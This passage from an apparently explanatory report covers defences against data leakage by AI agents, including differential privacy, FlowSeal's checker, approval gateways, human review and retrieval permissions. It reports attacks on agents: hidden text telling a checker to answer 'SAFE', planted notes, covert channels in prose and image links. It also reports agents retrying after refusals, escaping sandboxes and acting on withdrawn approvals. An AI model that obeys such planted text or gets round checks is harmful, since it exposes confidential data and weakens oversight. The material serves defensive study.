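This is a differencing attack. Requiring groups of at least five people wouldn't prevent it, since both groups are large enough. The same subtraction would reveal one contract's price from the average for twelve contracts and the average for the other eleven. With only two suppliers, either could work out the other's price from a single average, because it knows its own.

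Making the answers slightly inaccurate helps less than one might expect. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, modelled a confidential database as a row of n bits, d₁ to dₙ. Each bit could record whether one employee earns more than £60,000. An analyst names any group q of employees and receives the number in that group who do, plus some error:

answer(q) = Σ dᵢ over all i in q, plus error

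The analyst needs a way to pick out groups. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains that an attacker can do this using facts it already has about each person, perhaps their department or start date.

Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an efficient algorithm can combine the answers and reconstruct almost all of the bits. Each answer gives the attacker an approximate equation about the bits, and with enough equations, very few sets of bits fit them all. For 10,000 employees, √n is 100. The theorem describes how the necessary error grows with n and doesn't set an exact threshold, but a system that answers to within a few people would be at risk.

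Commercial products can reveal individual records through the answers they permit. According to lecture slides from Harvard University (2025), Aircloak advertised that its product Diffix let analysts ask unlimited statistical questions with only minimal error. Cohen and Nissim asked for sums over random groups, used the answers to reconstruct individual records, and collected a $5,000 bounty from Aircloak.

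### Adding noise and keeping a privacy budget

The standard defence is to add random noise to the answers, choose its size by a rule and limit the number of questions. *Airavat* (Roy, Setty and colleagues, 2010) used this approach to let outsiders run their own programs on a company's confidential data.

Their system relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the published result. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one record is missing from D′. A computation F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

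Pr[F(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including a person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.105. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether the record was included, even with extensive background knowledge. A nonzero δ would allow a small probability of results that would be impossible without the record.

The usual way to achieve this for a numerical result f is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is

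b = Δf / ε

where Δf, the sensitivity, is the most that adding or removing one record can change f. If no salary exceeds £200,000, the sensitivity of a team's total pay is £200,000. With ε = 1, the scale is also £200,000, and the average size of the error equals the scale. Somebody who tries the differencing attack on two noisy totals gets the leaver's salary plus an error with a standard deviation of £400,000, which is worthless.

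The noise also makes the answer useless to an honest analyst. An error of £200,000 in the total salary of ten people puts the average out by £20,000. With 10,000 people, the same error would put it out by only £20. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about large groups, and twelve contracts are far too few. The buyer also wants to know which supplier is cheapest, but differential privacy is meant to obscure the effect of any one contract.

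The privacy loss grows with each question. If one noisy answer can change the odds by a factor of e^ε₁ and a second, with independent noise, by e^ε₂, then the two together can change them by

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

Twenty answers at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 2, which allows one record to change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of up to about 7.4. An attacker could also ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the noise by a factor of ten. Airavat therefore gives each dataset a privacy budget and subtracts ε for every result. Once the budget is used up, Airavat no longer releases results automatically. The analyst can still run programs, but the results keep the confidentiality labels of the data.

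### Running an outsider's program

In Roy and colleagues' main example, a shop sells an analyst the right to study its customer records. The analyst writes a program that processes one record at a time. The program could be malicious, so the operating system prevents it from using the network or leaving files for the analyst to collect. The program passes its numbers to a component written by Airavat's developers, which sums them, adds noise to the total and releases the result.

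The program could still leak information through the numbers it reports, for instance by reporting a million orders if a certain customer is in the data and none otherwise. Airavat requires the analyst to declare a range in advance, such as 0 to 25 items per customer per day, and adds enough noise to cover that range. If the program reports a million, Airavat substitutes a number within the range, such as 12.5, which the noise then hides. It doesn't warn the analyst, because a warning would reveal that something unusual was in the data.

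Text is harder to protect, because a program that lists the shop's products could spell out a customer's record in a made-up product name. Airavat therefore requires the analyst to name the products before the program runs. "How many iPods and pens did the shop sell?" is allowed and uses 2ε of the budget, but "List every product and its sales" needs a program that the shop trusts. Airavat also fixes the number and order of the results. In the reported tests, these protections added at most 32% to the running time.

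Secure research environments, which statistical offices and health services run for outside researchers, usually rely on people to decide what may be released. The researchers analyse personal records on computers from which they can't copy anything, and trained staff inspect each table before releasing it. A checker can refuse a table with a count so small that it might identify someone. But a checker who sees only one table at a time won't notice that subtracting it from last month's table isolates a single patient, so the staff need a record of earlier releases.

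An agent with a narrow job could work similarly, by writing analysis programs and receiving only noisy totals or answers from a fixed list, but most office tasks produce prose.

### Prose has room for almost anything

If the software limits the buyer's summary to 500 words and a hijacked model can choose each word from a list of 1,000, the summary could carry about 5,000 bits, enough for 38 encryption keys of 128 bits each. A summary that had to read naturally would carry less, but there is no simple way to calculate how much less. Shortening the summary reduces the risk but doesn't provide a useful guarantee.

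A system can limit leakage by controlling how the text is generated. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small model on a user's device that reads a private document and works with a larger model in the cloud. The cloud model sees only what the user has approved, such as the question. For each word or part of a word, it sends a list of likely candidates with their probabilities. The small model shifts the probabilities towards candidates that the document supports, then picks one. Software on the device measures the size of each shift and subtracts it from a budget, β. Once the budget is used up, the remaining text depends only on the cloud model's suggestions.

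Yuan and colleagues measure the budget in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits, and prove that the finished answer reveals at most β nats about the document on average. A random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats. A budget of 4 nats guarantees that the cloud's chance of guessing the code is at most 34%, which might not reassure a company much.

The guarantee also reduces accuracy when the budget is small. On school-level maths problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud, the smallest local model got 41% right on its own and 83% with the cloud's help and an unlimited budget. These answers used 52 to 72 nats on average. With budgets of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to that of the cloud model without the numbers. The buyer's summary would probably have the same problem, because it is useful only if it depends heavily on the contracts. Budgets add up here too, so ten answers at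 16 nats each could reveal 160 nats.

The same study found that private data can leak without appearing in the final text. In a common method for speeding up generation, the small model drafts the next few words and the cloud model accepts or rejects them. Yuan and colleagues hid a six-digit code in the private document and ran 48 sessions. The code never appeared in an answer, but in five sessions all six digits reached the cloud in a rejected draft.

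### Asking the agent to judge its own disclosures

A company that can't calculate a limit on how much free text can leak may instead have a model read each message and judge whether it reveals a secret. The easiest way is to put instructions in the agent's own prompt. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails, using personal agents that hold someone's private records and deal with outsiders who want them.

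One of the prompts they tested came from an earlier project, SPR, which had used an automated search to improve attacks and defences in turn. The prompt told the agent to check who was asking, request consent from the person concerned and wait for that person's own reply. Against SPR's attacks, an agent with this prompt leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items.

But the procedure starts only if the model detects a request for information in messages the attacker writes. Shim and colleagues devised three types of attack that avoid looking like a request. The first presents disclosure as routine collaboration on a shared document. In the second, the agent writes nothing sensitive but reveals the truth by what it leaves unchanged. The third splits the request and the disclosure between two channels. These attacks raised leakage to between 43.8% and 75.6%.

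Making the prompt stricter didn't reliably help. SPR's second prompt was better than its first at stopping the attacks the search had produced, but worse against all three new ones. A fixed procedure offers little protection when the attacker can influence whether the model treats it as applicable.

### An interceptor outside the conversation

Shim and colleagues' alternative, FlowSeal, puts the check in the software that carries out tool calls. The company first registers its sensitive records, along with each record's owner and permitted recipients. When the agent reads a record, the software notes this and applies the record's restrictions to anything derived from it, as FIDES does.

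Before any tool writes or shares something, the interceptor checks the recipient. It allows the call if the recipient is trusted and refuses it if the recipient is blocked. For anyone else, it sends the proposed text to a second model, along with the protected records that this recipient may not see. The second model answers only `SAFE` or `BLOCKED`, because an explanation could itself disclose protected information. It isn't given the conversation, so a misleading story about a shared project doesn't reach it unless the agent copies the story into the message. The agent also gets instructions for requesting consent through the proper channel.

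Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times with each defence and used another model to judge the results. They tested SPR's three prompts, a shorter privacy prompt from the PrivacyLens benchmark, and FAN, a filter that has a model judge outgoing text. The first three columns of figures give the share of sensitive items leaked, and the last gives the share of harmless tasks completed.

| Defence | Collaboration attack | Omission attack | Split-channel attack | Harmless tasks completed |
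|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, first prompt | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| SPR, second prompt | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| SPR, third prompt | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| PrivacyLens prompt | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| FAN output filter | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% across all eight types of attack in the study, including those from earlier benchmarks. It completed nearly as many harmless tasks as the first SPR prompt, which completed the most but leaked far more. FAN examined outgoing text but did badly on both leakage and task completion. Shim and colleagues attribute its low completion rate to its not tracking where the text came from.

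Each run cost about $0.017 more with the protection than without it, and took 37% longer. Most of the extra work came from agents rewriting messages the interceptor had blocked. Leakage also stayed below 2% on the collaboration attack when Shim and colleagues switched the agent to two other models. All three models are well behind today's strongest, which might detect more of the attacks unaided.

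### Where the checker goes wrong

Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal never releases text derived from a protected record to an unauthorised recipient unless the second model wrongly outputs `SAFE`. The interceptor guarantees that the check takes place, but most of the difficulty lies in determining what counts as a disclosure, which still depends on a language model's output.

Both security and usefulness depend on this model, according to an experiment that removed one component at a time. When the interceptor refused every unknown recipient without consulting the model, leakage on the collaboration attack was 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. When the interceptor approved every unknown recipient, leakage rose to 24.9%. Removing the instructions in the agent's prompt raised leakage from 0.5% to 8.8%, although Shim and colleagues describe those instructions as not critical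 to security. The instructions evidently help the agent avoid some leaks that the checker would miss.

The checker's main weakness is paraphrase. It can miss a sensitive fact that the agent has reworded or buried in a longer sentence. It also sometimes blocks a harmless message that only mentions a record by name. Shim and colleagues expect that an attacker could also split one fact among several messages that each look harmless alone. In another failure, the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered as sensitive.

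In another test, on live Gmail and Notion accounts, the omission attack leaked 34.7% of sensitive items past a rival defence, PrivacyChecker, and none past FlowSeal. But only facts that appeared word for word counted as leaks, so the test couldn't have detected the paraphrases that are hardest for the checker to catch.

Prompt injection is a more serious gap for the contracts. Shim and colleagues exclude it from their study and suggest leaving it to other tools. The supplier's contract would be one of the protected records that the checker reads, and its white text could contain an instruction to answer `SAFE`. A hijacked agent could add the same instruction to its outgoing message. The release would then no longer be robust, because the attacker's text could influence the decision. FIDES's reader rule avoids this because it compares lists of names and doesn't read the text. Costa and colleagues'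 software applies FIDES's rules outside the model, although Shim and colleagues describe FIDES as leaving enforcement to the model. The two systems haven't been tested against each other.

With FlowSeal, agents also fail to deliver many records that the owner would agree to release. In a separate test, outsiders had a legitimate need for sensitive records and the owner was ready to consent. The agent delivered 32.7% of the records with FlowSeal, against 61.0% to 85.6% with the four other defences tested, mainly because it asked for consent less often with FlowSeal. The buyer's task also involves a disclosure that the owner wants to make. If the agent did ask for consent, the buyer's approval would make the plant manager a trusted recipient for the twelve contracts themselves, because FlowSeal ties consent to a record and a recipient. A hijacked agent could then send the manager the full contracts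 instead of the summary.

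## How is deciding on an action separated from carrying it out?

The buyer's consent in FlowSeal covered too much because it specified a record and a recipient but no particular message. A single-use approval for one exact message would let the manager receive the summary without also letting a hijacked agent send the contracts. To enforce such an approval, a company needs software that compares the approved message with the one about to be sent.

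### The model proposes and a gateway executes

In the usual arrangement, the model can only propose an action. A separate gateway holds the credentials, checks the proposal and carries it out. The buyer's email would go through these steps:

1. The model asks to send the summary to the plant manager.
2. The gateway turns this into one complete action. It looks up the manager's address in the company directory and makes a fixed copy of the summary.
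3. The gateway checks the complete action against the company's rules and, where they require it, asks a person.
4. If the action passes, the gateway sends that copy with a mail credential that the model never receives.
5. The gateway reports the result to the model.

The fixed copy matters because an approval to "send summary.pdf" would leave the agent free to change the file before it goes out.

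Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, divide company agents into a part that decides to request an action and a gateway that decides whether to allow it and carries it out. They warn that this division protects anything only if the two parts also have separate credentials and privileges. If the agent's code ran on the gateway's machine, a hijacked agent might read the mail password there and send email without the gateway's approval.

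### What an approval has to fix

*From Intent to Execution Grant* specifies how to tie permission to a single action. Software writes the action's details in a standard format and uses them to compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any detail changes. The grant of permission contains this fingerprint. Just before execution, the gateway computes the fingerprint again and refuses the action if the two differ.

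Each detail that an approval leaves open gives a hijacked agent some freedom:

| Detail left open | What a hijacked agent could do with the approval |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Send the approved summary to the supplier |
| Fields or text | Send the manager the full contracts |
| Amount | Pay a supplier more than the approved sum |
| Time | Send an old comparison after the prices have changed |
| Number of uses | Repeat an approved payment |

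The proposal's worked example is a payment. A treasury team asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to an approved recipient called Alice. The agent proposes 7,500 with a fee of at most 25. A fixed company rule caps transfers at 10,000, and a stricter operating rule at 9,000. The software also needs current evidence that Alice is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved. It refuses if any of this is missing, expired or contradictory. Otherwise, it issues a grant for exactly this transfer. Changing the recipient to Bob changes the fingerprint, so the grant no longer works. The grant also stops working when it expires or after one use.

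Ensuring that each grant is used only once requires one authoritative record of its state. Without it, two copies of a request could both get through before the gateway marked the grant as used. In each of 100 trials, the proposal's test program received 32 simultaneous requests for one grant and carried out exactly one.

That program handles a single kind of transfer and keeps its grants in memory, so the tests show only that it follows its own specification. The scheme also starts after somebody has turned the user's request into a structured statement, so it can't catch a mistake in that translation.

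### When something changes after the approval

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In each, an agent did something its approval didn't cover. In 12 cases, nothing had changed between the approval and the action, but the approval had been too narrow from the start, for instance because the prompt omitted part of the command that later ran. In the other 5, the approval remained usable after a change, such as a new version of an approved script.

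Checking again just before execution narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because the buyer could withdraw approval between the second check and the send. In one experiment, a second check refused approvals that the owner had already withdrawn but let through those withdrawn immediately afterwards. Santos-Grueiro proposes making the check and the change one indivisible step. If a different service holds the approvals, it issues a single-use reservation, which the receiving service uses up as it makes the change. The company has to keep the reservation's lifetime short because it can stay valid until it expires, even if approval is withdrawn. The added checks took less than a millisecond on average, in operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

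A gateway also has to check that a single approval meets every condition for a send. Suppose the buyer approves sending a summary on Monday, and a supplier amends its contract on Tuesday. The buyer approves the send again, then withdraws the second approval. Monday's approval is still active, but only the withdrawn one matches the current contract. If the gateway checks separately whether any approval is active and whether any approval matches the current contract, both checks pass even though no single approval meets both conditions.

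A company can't rely on the model to check that an approval still holds. In 36 runs per model, none involving an attacker, the owner withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact while the agent was working. The prompt had told the agent to act only while its approval held. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. In 14 of the 36 cases, the agents could have discovered the change by reading again, but GPT still went ahead in 8 of these and Sonnet in 9.

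### A trade that waits for a second person

In Yu and colleagues' example, a portfolio manager asks an agent to check and submit a share trade for a fund. The fund's mandate limits the portfolio's carbon intensity, its exposure to high-carbon companies and the size of any one holding. A compliance service stores the mandate, and nothing in the request can change it. The model chooses the next step, but other software supplies the holdings and emissions figures, so the model can't insert a false number.

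When the agent submits the trade, the software runs the mandate check again and clears the trade if it is within the limits. If the trade breaks a limit and the request includes an override, the software holds the trade until someone other than the submitter, who has permission to approve overrides, agrees. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the software refused an override from the portfolio manager and one from a submitter who had override permission, but accepted one from a separate compliance officer.

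The prototype records cleared trades without executing them, and each question ran only three times. A hijacked agent could submit a damaging trade that stays within the mandate, and the software would clear it without anyone's approval. The mandate limits what the fund may hold but doesn't record what the manager asked for that day. An approval for one exact trade would record that, but the manager would have to answer one more prompt.

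### An agent that loses permission partway through

The contract agent needs a rule that depends on what it has already done. Common policy engines evaluate each request separately, so a rule that allows outside email still allows it after the agent has opened a contract. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes recording the session and checking that record before each action. In this design, one component decides whether to allow the action, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data enforce the decision.

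The purchasing agent would lose its permission to send anything outside the company once it opened the first contract, as under Silverlock's Trust Ratchet. It should therefore look up the suppliers' credit ratings before opening any contracts.

The plant manager works inside the company, so this rule wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from sending the manager all twelve contracts. Besides allowing or refusing an action, Tallam's design can change it, postpone it or refer it to a person. The company could therefore have the software ask the buyer before the agent sends anything based on the contracts to a colleague who doesn't have access to them. The design can also undo some completed actions, but undoing an email doesn't help once the manager has read it.

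Tallam measured only the core of the policy engine, which took a few millionths of a second per decision. Nobody has yet tested the full design with a working agent.

### How often reviewers catch a harmful request

Both designs rely on a person in the end. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that works, using cases much like the buyer's. In one, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the request is harmful only because of where the file's contents came from.

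Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts. The third and fourth groups saw the same facts, but the fourth group's prompt joined them into a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
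|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing people more information seems to have helped considerably. The benefit of the final statement is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. The statement brought no improvement when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as both groups approved 7 of 30 harmful requests in those cases.

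These figures may flatter the reviewers. Half of the requests were harmful, whereas a buyer might approve hundreds of honest ones before meeting an attack, and would probably be less alert by then. A hijacked agent can also ask again. If each attempt had a 24.2% chance of approval and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.242)⁵ ≈ 0.75

One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The gateway should therefore record each refusal and apply it to other ways of producing the same result.

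Software can also refuse some requests before anyone sees them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares them with the user's restriction. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. Automatic blocking seems the better choice when the restriction is clear enough for software to apply.

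### Would fewer prompts help?

People who face too many approval prompts may stop reading them or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do (some reports involved both). The study attributes much of the automatic approval to fatigue, since users could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't show how often approval works, because people seldom report a session in which nothing went wrong.

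The system could ask people to approve only actions that are irreversible or affect someone outside the company. The buyer would then approve the final email, but not each contract the agent reads. This would save a lot of time, but there is little evidence so far that it makes people better at catching harmful requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For a second group, a model let 8 routine actions through and left the participants to decide on the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones.

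The first group approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions, and the second 46.1%. Many of these approvals were for a phone call to the airport, which most people probably considered helpful. Without that call, the figures are 32.4% and 39.8%, so the second group, which saw fewer prompts, still did no better. But sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts are too few to produce the fatigue of a long working day. The agent also overreached on its own, with no attacker trying to make its requests persuasive.

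A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan estimates that this group's blocking rate for unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action. Letting users set the rules didn't solve the problem, mainly because they put off most of the decisions.

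Asking less often is still reasonable because it leaves people time to read the remaining prompts, but those prompts need to show more than the current action. If the buyer never sees the agent open the contracts, the request to send the email has to show which contracts the email's text draws on. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user could undo the action.

### Network limits and sandboxes

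Some agent tools don't ask the user to approve actions that stay inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the sandbox limits the damage only if someone has configured it correctly. An "always allow" button extends the agent's permissions without any such limit.

A sandbox and a network rule are the last barrier if every earlier check fails. The purchasing agent's sandbox might permit connections only to the model server, the contract store and the gateway. If the model followed the planted line and wrote a program to upload the contracts, the connection to the supplier's server would fail. The rule must also cover name lookups, because the `ping` leak used only those. Data can also leak through a permitted website that accepts uploads, because the attacker may have an account there.

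The two architectures above offer little evidence on this barrier. Yu and colleagues include outbound controls and isolation in their design but report no attack on either, and Tallam tested only the policy engine. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases of their own agents getting past sandboxes or network restrictions during tests and training.

A limit on the sandbox also doesn't stop traffic that starts outside it. As in the SpAIware attack, the agent's answer could include an image address that contains a rival's price, and the buyer's laptop would send out the price when the chat window loads the image. Link previews can cause the same leak, because a chat or mail program may open a link before anyone clicks it. The company therefore has to control how software displays the agent's answer, by loading images only from approved hosts and turning off previews. An ordinary link sends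 nothing until someone clicks it, but a hijacked agent can give the buyer a convincing reason to click.

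## How is a retrieval pipeline kept from exposing too much?

The purchasing agent has so far read twelve contracts from a known folder. More often, an agent has to search for what it needs through a retrieval pipeline, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The pipeline may cover every document a company has, so a mistake in it can expose far more than twelve contracts.

### From document to context

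The pipeline does the first three steps below in advance and the last two each time someone asks a question:

1. It splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists.
3. The pipeline stores the embeddings in an index, with a pointer from each one to its text. The index usually sits in a vector database, which can find similar lists quickly.
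4. The embedding model converts the question into a list q, and the database finds the k passages whose lists d are most similar to it.
5. The pipeline inserts those passages into the model's context.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common. An attacker can gain something at each step:

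| Step | By writing to it | By reading from it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Add false passages, or separate a clause from its exceptions | The full text of every document |
| Embedding | Make chosen text look relevant to unrelated questions | Each passage and question as it arrives |
| Indexing | Delete passages or change the record of who may read them | Embeddings, which can reveal the text behind them |
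| Searching | Choose what the model sees | What employees ask, and which documents match |
| Inserting | Put instructions straight into the context | The passages found for each user |

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes one attack on the embedding step. A tampered model places any passage containing a certain rare word near a point the attacker has chosen, so the passage is retrieved for the wrong questions and displaces relevant ones. This attack requires control of the embedding model, whereas a supplier can add text at the first step just by submitting a contract.

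### How an index loses permissions

The pipeline has to read documents to index them, so companies tend to run it under a service account, an account for software instead of a person, with access to everything. The document store checks that account's permissions and provides the text. The index doesn't record who may see the text unless somebody has written code to copy each document's list of readers too. When an employee searches, the pipeline uses its own permissions instead of the employee's, like the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy", and can return text the employee isn't allowed to see.

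*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that pgvector, which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, keeps PostgreSQL's existing rules on which rows each user may read. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it claims that vector databases have no access control of their own and so leave it to each company's application code.

Without such rules, ranking by relevance offers almost no protection, since a confidential passage can be the best match for a question. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), searches without a permission check returned data belonging to another tenant (one of several customers or departments sharing a system) in 98% to 100% of probes. A similar test of records in agents' memories, in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), found forbidden items in 82,266 of 100,000 contexts. Both tests were run without permission checks,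 so these figures don't measure how often working products leak.

### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the plant manager asks an agent, "What do we pay for pump housings?" The pipeline returns the three closest passages, and the six closest in the index are these:

| Rank | Passage | May the manager read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price clause in supplier A's contract | No |
| 2 | Price clause in supplier B's contract | No |
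| 3 | Plant budget for pump parts | Yes |
| 4 | Price clause in supplier C's contract | No |
| 5 | Purchasing guide | Yes |
| 6 | Minutes of a plant meeting | Yes |

The result depends on where the company applies the manager's permissions:

| Method | Search returns | Model receives |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Filter after the search | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Filter before the search | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
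| Separate index for plant staff | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |

Filtering after the search keeps the contracts from the model, but two confidential clauses have already left the database and may end up in the pipeline's logs. The manager also misses two useful passages. Fetching 20 passages and then filtering them would help, unless the contracts filled all 20 places. A manager who normally gets three passages and now gets one might also guess that confidential documents matched.

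Tests of filtering after the search seem to conflict. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites a test by Namboothiri in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, a filter of this kind kept all forbidden items out of the model's context. The two tests may be counting different things, since passages that the pipeline fetches and then discards are exposed to the pipeline but not to the model.

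Filtering first also seems to improve the answers. In the same memory study, it raised the share of relevant, permitted items in the top five by about 30 percentage points compared with an unfiltered search, because forbidden items no longer took up places. It did no better than filtering after the search, but the comparison favored late filtering because each test included only eight distracting items and the late filter had 20 places to work with.

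A database that enforces the rule itself also protects against mistakes in application code, because every search has to pass through the rule, including searches by code written later. *Beyond Similarity Search* simulated such mistakes over 1,000 queries and found leaks in two of them, compared with none under PostgreSQL's row-level filtering, but two leaks are too few to show a reliable difference.

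Separate indexes make the boundary even simpler, but they suit departments better than individual documents. The twelve contracts already have two reader lists, because Carla may not read the twelfth, and a large company could have thousands of lists. The indexes also need separate credentials. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) gave each tenant its own isolated deployment. No attack prompt extracted another tenant's data, but the defence stopped only 92% of 55 infrastructure attacks, which targeted database credentials and shared logs.

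Letting the model read everything and then filtering its answer works much less well. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. This eliminated long verbatim copying, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

### Who makes the permission check

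*Privacy Conductor* (2026) uses ordinary code between the documents and the model to control what the model receives. The code checks the user's role and relationship to the document, but never reads the text of the request. A hijacked agent that claims to be helping with an audit therefore gets the same documents as it would without that claim.

Some systems have a model infer what a user should see. According to Liu and colleagues, one such filter, ARBITER, scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed and mistaken decisions (1 is perfect). A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. But fixed rules depend on accurate records of who may read what, and Liu and colleagues cite defences that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of those records were wrong.

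Some pipelines also follow links, for instance from a contract to the supplier's other contracts, so one permission check at the start isn't enough. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks again at every link.

### Old permissions and saved answers

An index that copies reader lists has to keep the copies up to date. If Carla moves to another department at 9 a.m. and the pipeline copies permissions at midnight, its filter will let her find the eleven contracts for another 15 hours. *Beyond Similarity Search* reports a benchmark in which a system that stored text and embeddings separately was out of date for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after each change. In a real company, most of the delay probably comes from the copying schedule. One solution is to filter with the copied permissions first, then check the document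 store for current permissions on the few passages about to enter the context.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies agents whose memory still returns a policy the company has revoked. A filter on the memory store can withhold the policy only if somebody has marked it as revoked. The study also proposes a guard that withholds a record when a newer fact contradicts it.

Deletion may also be incomplete. Many vector databases mark an embedding as deleted but leave it in the index until the next rebuild. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that an attacker can reconstruct text from these embeddings. It proposes encrypting the embeddings, keeping the key on a separate system and discarding the key when the user asks for deletion.

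To save time and money, a company may cache answers and reuse them when someone asks the same question, which bypasses the search. If the buyer asks which supplier is cheapest and the manager asks the same thing an hour later, the cache could return the buyer's answer without any permission check. A safer cache would reuse an answer only for someone who may currently read every document used to produce it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, suggests not sharing caches between users. It also describes an experiment in which researchers recovered large parts of other users' queries from a shared service through a side channel, an indirect clue such as response time.

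### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker can often recover a document's text from its embedding, which a company might guard less carefully than the document because it looks like meaningless numbers. With the Vec2Text method, the attacker guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and revises the guess to bring that embedding closer to the stolen one.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted this method to two commercial embedding models and one open one. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters in five categories, with 800 samples in each. The attack worked best on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, where it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. Passages in an index are usually much longer. These results don't show how much of a whole page an attacker could recover, but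 80 characters is enough for a part, a quantity and a price.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published attack methods and finds that, besides the stolen embeddings, all of them require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. An attacker can easily get access to the model if the company uses a commercial one that anyone can pay to query.

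*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving the embeddings their own access rules and network isolation, and separately securing the table that links them to documents. Encryption can also help. Liu and colleagues cite a scheme that keeps the index searchable by preserving the distances between embeddings. It reduced the overlap between recovered and original text from 83 to 12 on BLEU, a 100-point scale. They warn that a low score can also mean the attack was weak. In one study of clinical notes, the Vec2Text attack recovered almost nothing even from unprotected embeddings, because it worked poorly on medical language.

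### When several people will read the answer

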